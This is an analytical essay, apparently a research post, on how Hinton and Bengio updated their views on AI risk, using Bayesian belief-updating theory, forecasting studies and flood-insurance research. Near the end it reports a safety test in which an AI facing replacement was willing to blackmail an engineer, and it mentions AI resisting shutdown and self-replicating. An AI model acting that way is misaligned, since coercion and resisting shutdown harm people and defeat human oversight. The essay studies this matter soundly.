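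Such a person could lose money. Believing that they will be at 20%, they agree in advance to sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 is scary. By the time they have to sell it, they think it is worth $50. (Collecting on the ticket would be another matter.)

Carlsmith derived from the averaging rule that nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability for something will grow x times. If a person at 1% thought they had a 20% chance of one day being at 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 2% to the average, so they should already be at 2% or higher. The limit is severe for confident sceptics. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that evidence will ever raise it above 0.2%.

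He had made the mistake himself. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Together, these estimates implied that if he saw such AI, he would be about 92% sure that humanity would survive it. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

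Hinton's case fits this criticism well, since he seems not to have considered his views about timing and control together. If Ford had asked him in 2018 how he would feel once machines more intelligent than people existed, he would probably have said he would be worried. He could have worked out at the time that he was likely to be alarmed one day, and been somewhat alarmed already.

### When growing alarm is reasonable

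Carlsmith himself pointed out that a rise in worry can be predictable without being a mistake. In an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles downriver. There will be a sign one mile down only if there is no waterfall. The person thinks a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. They are 80% sure that in a mile they will see no sign and their risk will rise to 10%. The 20% chance that they will see the sign, and their risk will fall to zero, balances this likely rise.

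Similarly, someone who thinks human-level AI is likely but probably harmless should worry slightly more each year that passes without a long halt in progress, until such AI arrives and turns out to be safe. The waterfall analogy justifies a rise from 8% to 10%, but a rise to 50% would need evidence about the size of the waterfall.

The averaging rule also applies only to a fixed claim, such as "AI will cause a catastrophe before 2070", and not to "AI will cause a catastrophe in the next 20 years", which covers different years each time someone says it. If Hinton had kept his date of 2070, he would have become more worried in the 2050s about the next 20 years without changing his mind about anything. This can't explain much of the change between 2018 and 2023, because the window moved by only five years.

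One reader of the essay raised another objection, citing economists' work on interest rates, which financial markets appear to misjudge in the same direction for years at a time. The reader argued that a perfectly rational learner can make such errors when what they are learning about changes slowly. Repeated revisions in one direction therefore don't prove that someone was unreasonable, although they are more suspicious if the person could have predicted that direction at the outset.

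A more specific objection was that the evidence available in 2020 favoured early human-level AI less clearly than it seems to in hindsight. OpenAI had claimed in 2018 that the computing power used for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. Some people concluded that the growth would have to stop and AI would then stagnate. The doubling time turned out to be more like 6 to 10 months, and researchers also found that they could get more out of each unit of computing power than Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws had implied. Progress could therefore continue for longer and more cheaply than a careful reader in 2020 had reason to expect. This is a good defence of people who had followed the cost of training runs and waited, but Hinton gave no sign in his interviews that he had followed it.

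This kind of reasoning also has a practical limit, because nobody has stable beliefs about very small probabilities. Carlsmith imagines someone being pressed for the probability that the next American president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then correct it to one in 10⁴⁰, and the questioner accuses them of changing their mind by a factor of ten billion. Thorstad, according to Carlsmith, doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense. A person who finds that an old estimate was careless should replace it, even if this makes them look inconsistent, and Carlsmith advises them to "just say oops".

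The limit on growth is therefore more useful for criticizing an old belief than a new one. If Hinton's estimate of the chance of takeover grew tenfold in 2023 on evidence he had a one-in-three chance of seeing, he made a mistake, but it may have been in the earlier estimate.

### Measuring too much movement

The averaging rule concerns expectations, so an outsider who sees only what a person came to believe can't check it directly. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that outsiders can use. It compares a belief's movement, which is the sum of its squared changes, with the fall in its uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the person assigns. It is zero when the person is sure either way and peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the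 expected fall in uncertainty.

The researcher in the example begins at 0.10, with an uncertainty of 0.09.

| | Probability | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models appear, she goes to 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.090 | −0.150 |
| They don't, she goes to 0.047 | 0.85 | 0.003 | 0.045 |
| Expected value | | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The two expected values match, as they should. Her reasoning is sound, but she would seem to have failed badly to an outsider who saw only the first row, because her belief moved a lot and she ended up less certain than before. The first row is the unlikely outcome, and the reassuring outcome that balances it didn't happen. A single jump therefore can't show that someone fails the test. The test needs many people, or many beliefs of one person, so that good and bad luck can average out.

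The test can detect a habit of changing one's mind without learning much. A reader of Carlsmith's essay gave the example of a person who keeps going from 20% to 30% and back. By the averaging rule, a person at 20% can assign at most a 2/3 chance to reaching 30%, and a person at 30% can assign at most a 7/8 chance to falling back to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or less than half of one percent. Each step adds 0.01 to the movement, so the twenty steps add 0.20, yet the person ends as uncertain as they started.

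Hinton and Bengio each made one large public change on timing, so Augenblick and Rabin's test is of little use for judging either of them. The forecasters who moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026 would be better subjects if they had stated probabilities throughout.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people change their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. If this holds for AI researchers, they should have reacted too little to Minerva, which beat the forecasts by a wide margin, and too much to GPT-4, which did about as well as the trend implied. That is roughly what happened, but we would expect the same if most of them never noticed Minerva.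 The study is a reason to doubt that the size of a person's reaction measures the strength of the evidence.

### Changing one's mind without new data

Bayes' rule, as used so far, gives no weight to Hinton's argument about digital intelligence, because he already knew the facts behind it. The philosopher Clark Glymour described this problem in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). If a person is already certain of a fact, its probability for them is 1 whether or not some theory is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 1, so the fact can't support the theory.

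In science, evidence that is already known can strongly support a new theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra shift, and physicists counted this strongly in favour of his theory, although nobody had made a new observation of Mercury.

Another philosopher, Daniel Garber, offered a solution in 1983. The usual form of Bayes' rule assumes that people immediately see everything that follows from what they believe, which nobody does. Einstein already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts, but in 1915 he learned that his theory implied the shift. Such a discovery is new information, so it can have a likelihood ratio like any other evidence.

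Garber's idea fits Hinton's case well. He had known for years that people can't copy their connection strengths into one another's brains and that engineers can copy a digital network exactly. At the start of 2023 he seems to have realised that these facts together might make digital networks the better form of intelligence. Suppose he had thought this 20% likely, and had given himself a 60% chance of finding a convincing argument for it if it was true and a 15% chance if it was false. The ratio of those chances is 4, so finding the argument should raise his belief from 20% to 50%, a large change he could have made without ever using a chatbot.

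The 15% figure is the most open to question, because clever people can find persuasive arguments for false conclusions. Someone who thinks clever people can nearly always do this should barely change their mind when they hear a persuasive argument. Hinton's argument has gaps, but others can examine the reasoning and don't have to rely on how much it impressed him.

A common objection to Garber is that Mercury's orbit still supports general relativity today, even though physicists have known the derivation for a century and learn nothing new from it. His solution is better at explaining why a belief changes at a particular moment than how strongly a fact supports a theory. The first explanation is the one we need for the question of what changed Hinton's mind.

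People can also change their minds because they think of a possibility that had never occurred to them. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, which they called "reverse Bayesianism". When a person adds a new possibility, they should shrink the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so that the odds between them stay the same. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AI will stay behind the brain for fifty years and a 20% chance that it will catch up sooner by imitating the brain. They then realise that it might overtake the brain by working differently, and give that 30%. The old possibilities shrink to 56% and 14%, which is still four to one.

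The rule doesn't determine how large the new share should be, so the 30% is arbitrary, and the result depends entirely on it. The averaging rule doesn't help either, because nobody can average over beliefs they might reach through an idea they have never had. At most, a cautious person can set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of". Carlsmith's complaint that people should have been worried in advance is therefore fair only for dangers they had already imagined.

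Hinton had imagined this possibility, at least in part. He had discussed communities of intelligent machines with Ford in 2018, and in January 2023 he explained weight sharing on the radio without alarm. He did not see what followed from it, so Garber describes his change of mind better than Karni and Vierø do. He therefore also had less excuse for having been calm.

### How far future evidence would move each side

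In April and May 2023, while Hinton was resigning and Bengio was reading about AI safety, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to debate AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or by people close to the organisation. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.

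The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. That definition excludes a future in which AI rules over a large and healthy human population, though this is part of what Hinton and Bengio fear.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them cited how governments and the public had responded to AI, and only some of the other three credited anything they had thought about during the project. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

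Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report the same lack of movement in a larger 2022 tournament, after four months of discussion and with rewards for persuasive arguments. AI is not unusual in this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% none, and 41% said it was complicated.

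Because argument had changed participants' forecasts so little, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what would change them. Participants proposed about 250 *cruxes*, meaning events, usually before 2030, that would change their forecasts. For the best of these, they estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe if it happened. The researchers could then calculate how much closer two people should expect their forecasts to be once they knew whether the event had happened.

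The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI outside the laboratory could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The pair with the middle result were a sceptic and a concerned participant, given the aliases Blake and Yael respectively.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
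| Probability of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Probability that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

If METR finds the abilities, Yael becomes more worried, Blake hardly changes, and the gap grows from 22.7 to about 30 percentage points. If it doesn't, Yael becomes less worried and the gap falls to about 19. Across both outcomes, the researchers expected the gap to shrink by about one point on average, or 5%.

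Even the one-point gain is a generous estimate. By the averaging rule, Yael's two possible future beliefs, weighted by Yael's own probabilities, must average 22.9%, so Yael should expect no convergence. The gain appears because the researchers combined the two people's probabilities for the METR finding into a compromise of about 22%, which makes the reassuring answer more likely than Yael believes. The pair would converge because Yael was somewhat wrong about METR, and Blake's belief would not change.

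Blake was unusually hard to move. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if METR had found these abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Someone with a very low forecast must consider such a large rise unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a person at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, which is the same limit as Carlsmith's.

Progress in ability alone moved almost nobody's forecast of AI risk. One question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and would have put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned participants gave it a 10% chance, and their median risk forecast was slightly lower if it happened. Something very like it happened in November 2026, when an Anthropic mathematician used the company's model Claude to prove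 the Riemann hypothesis. By their own forecasts, this should have left both sides' views about where they were.

The disagreement did not come simply from different timelines for AI's abilities either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median answers of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, they gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, to at least one of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. As in the researcher's table, the sceptics agreed that there was a danger, and much of the argument was about when it would come.

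The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. A theoretical solution to the problem of giving AI the right goals would have cut the concerned group's median forecast to 2% and left the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses what leading optimists and pessimists said on Lex Fridman's podcast, and similarly concludes that they differ mainly over causes and predictions rather than moral values.

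A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the sceptics' distrust was justified. Long arguments about the future usually fail, the reader wrote, and one that doesn't persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record is probably not good enough to be an exception. Another reader suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory because it was predicting something that has never happened. Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on how well the sceptics have predicted AI. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk*, a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, checked 38 forecasts that had come due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both underestimated progress in AI.

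Both groups would have changed their minds most readily if people like themselves had done so. The most informative crux for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would come to think the risk was much higher. For the concerned group, it was whether five respected safety researchers would come to think the risk was much lower. Most of the sceptics who answered said their own forecasts would not change at all if those researchers changed their minds.

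The study therefore gives some idea of how much participants treated Hinton's and Bengio's warnings as evidence. It ran until 31 May, the day after the extinction statement appeared, and the sceptics' median barely rose. One concerned participant cut a forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because the public mood had shifted, "currently culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures".

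## Whether emotion and attention did part of the work

New evidence and new arguments can explain much of what Hinton and Bengio came to believe in 2023. They may not fully explain how much the danger then mattered to them, since both men had long known the case for worrying.

The trigger hypothesis is that talking to a fluent chatbot made a danger Hinton and Bengio already knew about easy to picture. On this view, they gave the risk higher priority because they could picture it, and they learned little from the chatbot about when advanced AI would arrive or whether people could control it. This is a form of reweighting, and it could be true of one man and not the other.

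The simplest form of the hypothesis fits the dates badly. In a radio interview broadcast six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Hinton still expected people and AI to reach "some kind of symbiosis". Bengio began by looking for the chatbot's mistakes, and his concern grew over several months. Fear of something vivid usually comes faster. According to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025), Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in June 2025 that ChatGPT had changed things for the general public, but that his own change came when he realised what digital intelligence could do that brains cannot. He was looking back two years, but his account matches what he said in May 2023.

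Chatbots may at least have drawn Hinton's and Bengio's attention to AI risk. Their fear may have come later, from reading, from worried colleagues or, in Bengio's case, from thinking about his grandson.

### Feelings and probabilities

Most theories of choice assume that people act on their judgment of how bad and how likely each outcome is. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argued from a review of earlier research that fear also affects behaviour directly. Fear depends much more on how vividly a person can imagine an outcome than on how likely it is.

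In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people said they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a brief but painful electric shock, they would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. Apparently the possibility of a shock caused most of the fear, and making the shock 99 times as likely added little.

If fear of AI takeover works like this, a person who had always thought takeover possible, and then pictured it for the first time, might be almost as frightened by a 5% chance of it as by a 50% chance. Their alarm would be weak evidence of how likely they thought takeover was.

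The closest evidence for the trigger hypothesis comes from studies of insurance. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or who know someone who has, are much more likely to insure against one. Some of them presumably now think another disaster is more likely, but Loewenstein and colleagues report that the difference remained after researchers controlled for that belief. This suggests that experience can change how much priority people give a risk without changing how likely they think it is.

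Feelings can also change beliefs. People who had just read a sad newspaper article gave higher estimates of the risk of death from unrelated causes. Hinton and Bengio might have shortened their timelines partly because they were afraid. Fear is unlikely to be the main reason, though, because thousands of other researchers shortened theirs over the same period without becoming more pessimistic about controlling AI.

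Whether fear improves a decision depends on whether the danger is real. In a card game devised by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues, players drew from four decks. Two paid well but carried occasional losses large enough to ruin anyone who kept drawing from them. Experienced players began to sweat slightly before reaching for one of these decks. Patients with damage to the front of the brain understood the game and wanted to win, but they didn't sweat beforehand and often went bankrupt. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the patients would have done better than everyone else if the frightening decks had been the profitable ones.

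### Insurance after a flood

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) studies how floods affect demand for flood insurance in the United States. The data cover about 27 million annual policies over 18 years, and 643 floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy it, and a flood barely changes the price. Flood maps are public and most communities have decades of records, so one more flood adds very little to what residents could already look up.

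They bought more insurance anyway. In flooded communities the number of policies per person rose by as much as 9% and then fell steadily, and after nine years there was no detectable effect. A town with 1,000 policies would have gone up to about 1,090 and then drifted back. (A graph in an article from LSE (2014) shows the pattern across 10,841 communities.)

People who saw the flood only on the news also bought more insurance. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, the increase was about a third as large as in the flooded one. It was just as large whether or not the two places had similar histories of flooding, although people would have learned much about their own risk only if the histories were similar.

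Gallagher's preferred explanation is that homeowners may learn sensibly from the floods they know about, then forget them or move away and sell to people who never knew. Consistent with this, insurance fell back faster where the population was growing. But the pattern also looks like an effect of vividness, and Gallagher could not rule out availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

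The later fall also doesn't show that the rise was a mistake. Most economists who study flood insurance think too few people have it. If so, homeowners were closer to the right decision just after a flood than just before it, and they went back to making the mistake as the memory faded. They may have had some reason to go without, since premiums for most of them are 30 to 40% higher than the damage the insurer expects.

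### From householders to scientists

These findings come mostly from students and householders, whose position differs from that of scientists judging their own field. Another flood on a well-mapped river adds little to what is known about the risk, but ChatGPT provided real information about timing, so a strong reaction to it is not in itself a sign of emotion. Scientists also have to defend their views to critics, whereas householders don't have to justify buying insurance.

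But people can remain afraid even when they know the facts. Loewenstein and colleagues note that people with phobias usually know they have little to fear. Hinton uses vivid images deliberately. According to TechSpot, he compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub that will grow up in a 2025 CBS interview, and called this the best way to understand the situation "emotionally".

The surveys of AI researchers are a bigger problem for the trigger hypothesis. Many researchers used the same chatbots, so if vivid experience led people to give AI risk more priority, it should have affected many of them. Yet the share who told AI Impacts that AI safety research should get more priority barely rose between 2022 and 2023. Agreeing in a survey takes no commitment, so the question might miss people who had always agreed in principle and only now felt strongly. Even so, if vividness changed Hinton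 and Bengio, it probably did so because of something particular to them.

### Concern that had been too low

A rival explanation is that Hinton and Bengio worried too little before 2023 because they did not want their life's work to be dangerous. This would be motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes affect which conclusions they accept. On this view, the emotional shock of 2023 corrected their error by removing that bias.

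Fear can make people avoid finding out whether they are in danger. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, researchers showed films about smoking and lung cancer to visitors at a state fair. Those who saw the most frightening film cut down on smoking but were less willing to have a chest X-ray.

In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton said his boss at Google had offered to let him stay, do safety research and say what he liked. He felt this wouldn't work, because nobody can take a company's money without being influenced by its interests, and "inevitably, you'll do self censorship". Such pressure better explains why he might have kept quiet about the risks than why he wasn't worried about them. He also called the popular story of the honest scientist who quit to tell the truth "a myth", saying he left mainly because he was 75 and could no longer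 program well.

In the same interview, Hinton said his worst decision was failing to see the dangers sooner. He had thought they were far off and that there would be plenty of time. When Bartlett pressed him on this a month earlier, Hinton answered that networks had been so primitive 20 or 30 years before that worrying about them becoming smarter than people seemed silly. That was a good reason not to worry in 2000, but it no longer held by 2020, when he was discussing GPT-3 with journalists.

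He denies doing anything he knew was wrong. He told Zhao at the end of 2025 that he had no "guilty regret", only regret in hindsight, and that he would do the same again with the same knowledge. But motivated reasoning doesn't require guilt, because people who succeed in avoiding an uncomfortable question don't know they are avoiding it.

Bengio has said that he was "looking the other way", and a company salary can't explain why. In an interview in The Singju Post (2026), he recalled that when technology companies recruited Hinton and LeCun in 2012 and 2013, he worried about the use of AI in personalised advertising and decided to stay at his university. Someone who turns down industry partly for that reason does not habitually ignore uncomfortable facts. But a takeover by AI would have reflected badly on the research itself, not just on what other people did with it, as advertising did.

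Both men's early warnings were mostly about what soldiers, governments and companies might do with AI. One would expect this if they were protecting their own work, but also if they thought an AI takeover was a long way off. Bengio's warnings about biased data count somewhat against the first explanation, since bias was a fault in the technology he had helped to build.

### What would separate the two explanations

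Both explanations imply that Hinton's and Bengio's feelings changed in 2023 and that they gave AI risk higher priority as a result. The explanations differ in what they imply about the years before and after.

| | If vividness inflated their concern | If the shock corrected neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Concern before 2023 | About as high as their beliefs justified | Lower than their beliefs justified |
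| As the novelty wears off | Falls back | Stays high, unless the old motives return |
| When new evidence arrives | Hardly changes | Rises or falls with the evidence |

The evidence from before 2023 suggests that Hinton and Bengio neglected the risk. Hinton dismissed it in 2018, and Bengio did not mention loss of control in his 2022 post on superintelligence. Both showed less concern than their own beliefs justified. It is harder to show that a motive was responsible, because someone who rarely thought about the subject would have left the same record.

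### Has the concern faded?

Both men have continued to warn about AI. In September 2026 Hinton briefed American senators. He was still arguing that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if no person intends harm (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). On 13 October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter that proposes a global organisation to write rules for containing AI with hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

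Hinton's persistence is weaker evidence against the vividness explanation than it seems. Flood insurance take-up took about nine years to return to its old level. If it fell at a steady rate, more than half of the increase would have remained after three and a half years, about as long as Hinton has been warning. AI companies also keep releasing new models, which could renew the effect. Gallagher found that when a second flood hit a community, take-up rose and fell again.

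Attention to AI can also sustain itself, because a newsfeed full of AI stories gives a person little chance to forget the subject. Hinton told Bartlett that three quarters of the stories in his phone's newsfeed were about AI, and that he found it hard to know whether the whole world was talking about it or it only seemed that way from his feed.

Hinton's reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a better test. He told Zhao that the model had disappointed him. When he asked it whether Geoffrey Hinton had won a Nobel Prize, its answer was no. He told it to try again, and its second answer was that he was confusing the prize with the Turing Award. Yet in the same interview he described his mission as warning people that AI might not need them once it was smarter than they were. His concern did not weaken, as it should have if it had depended on amazement at each new chatbot.

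### Has it moved in both directions?

Hinton has put several numbers on the risk.

| When | What Hinton said about the risk |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 50%, which he called "very sloppy" |
| 2025, on CBS | 10 to 20% that AI takes control |
| June 2025 | 10 to 20% that AI wipes people out |
| 9 September 2026 | 10% is a reasonable guess for extinction, and 1% would be foolish |
| 21 October 2026 | 1% that AI will destroy humanity |

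The last two figures are hard to reconcile. *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Hinton dismissed an estimate of 1% on the BBC programme Newsnight. Six weeks later, the headline of Alpañés's interview with him in El País, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026), included his words "I'm not a doomer" and a figure of 1%. He could consistently give AI a 15% chance of taking control and a 1% chance of destroying humanity if he expected most AI rulers to be kind. But he had also put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, and nothing that happened in those six weeks would justify cutting the risk by a factor of ten.

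The most likely explanation is that his numbers are guesses. He told Bartlett that 10 to 20% was "just gut", based on the hope that clever people with enough resources would find a solution. On Newsnight he said that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate. So neither the fall from 50% in 2023 nor the headline figure of 1% shows that he became less worried.

His statements about timing have moved more consistently. In 2023 he spoke of five to twenty years. On Newsnight he said that the period in which a catastrophe might happen had shrunk from 30–50 years to 10–20, and was now perhaps 10 or less. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview, reports that he said in October that people might have only one or two years left to prepare. But he also told Zhao that predicting AI ten years ahead was "much too far", so these estimates are rough.

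He seems to have given little weight to the disappointing release of GPT-5. He told Zhao that the release didn't mean progress had stalled, and that the money and talent going into AI would bring superintelligence even sooner than he had expected. One weak release is not much evidence against a trend, and progress in 2026 proved him right, but this is not a clear case of good news making him less worried.

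Hinton told Zhao that for a while he "couldn't see a good scenario", but now he could. The reason was his idea of giving AI maternal instincts, which he was already promoting in August 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported it. He was also slightly more optimistic about politicians after the Senate briefing, though he sensibly added that the senators who came were already more interested in AI risk than most.

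Until the El País headline, he gave much the same estimate of the risk after the new hope as before it, though the hope might have been expected to lower it. He may have come to think superhuman AI more likely to arrive soon but less likely to cause disaster if it did, so that the two changes cancelled out. As an invented example, suppose that in 2023 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 30% chance of causing disaster if it did, for a total risk of 15%. If he now gives it a 90% chance of arriving but only a 17% chance of causing disaster, the total is still about 15%. It is equally possible that he is just repeating a figure he is used to.

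Steady concern can also be reasonable when the probability is uncertain. According to Constantin, Hinton told The Guardian that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Nobody would get on at 1% either, so the right decision is the same across a wide range of estimates. The comparison works less well for AI, because Hinton thinks people can't opt out of it. If they have to choose how much money and progress to give up for safety, a 20% risk justifies giving up far more than a 1% risk does.

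### Blackmail, and Bengio's optimism

Bengio has responded more clearly to new evidence. In one safety test, researchers gave an AI planted files showing that a new version was about to replace it, and fake emails suggesting that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The AI was willing to blackmail the engineer. Bengio described the test in early 2026 and made clear that it was a simulation with planted evidence. He said the AI might be imitating the human wish to stay alive, or might have reasoned that it had to stay switched on to finish its task, but nobody knew which explanation was right.

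The blackmail result should not have changed Bengio's mind much, since he had warned the Senate in 2023 that AI might resist being turned off. If he gave a 70% chance that some test would show this, seeing it could multiply his probability of catastrophe by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. But the story is unusually vivid, so it is a good test of whether he would overreact. He called the behaviour "troublesome", and in the same interview he explained why he had become more optimistic. Hinton told the story to both One Decision and Zhao, calling it "very scary" the second time, and never mentioned that the emails were fake.

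Bengio's optimism has an emotional source as well as a scientific one. He says in The Singju Post that he first escaped his anxiety by concentrating on what he could do about the risks. He started looking for a way to build AI that is safe by design only after that, and came to think there might be one. He still warned of catastrophic outcomes from people misusing AI or from AI acting on its own.

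He had also become less certain about dates. In 2023 he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, but in early 2026 he called himself "fairly agnostic about timelines". He pointed to measurements by the evaluator METR, which at the time showed that the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. At that pace, the length would grow in five years from half an hour to about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, which he described as human level. His new view was a projection with wide uncertainty on both sides. This was an improvement on his narrow range from 2023, and fear alone is unlikely to have produced it.

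### Public commitment

Hinton and Bengio might also keep warning because they have committed themselves in public. Hinton told Bartlett that warning people is now his main mission, and Bengio runs an organisation founded to make AI safe. Both would find it embarrassing to withdraw their warnings, especially under attack. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. According to Constantin, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. The distinction is fair, but it also makes his position hard to refute and therefore easy to keep. LeCun is under similar pressure because he has dismissed the danger for years, so his continued calm after the Hugging Face break-in is no better as evidence than their continued warnings.

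Commitment can explain why a person repeats a warning, but it doesn't as easily explain why he volunteers reasons for hope. Hinton's good scenario and Bengio's optimism are therefore better signs than their signatures on another letter that they are still weighing the question. However, both are most hopeful about solutions they are promoting themselves. If wanting to think well of their own work once made them too calm about AI, it could do so again.
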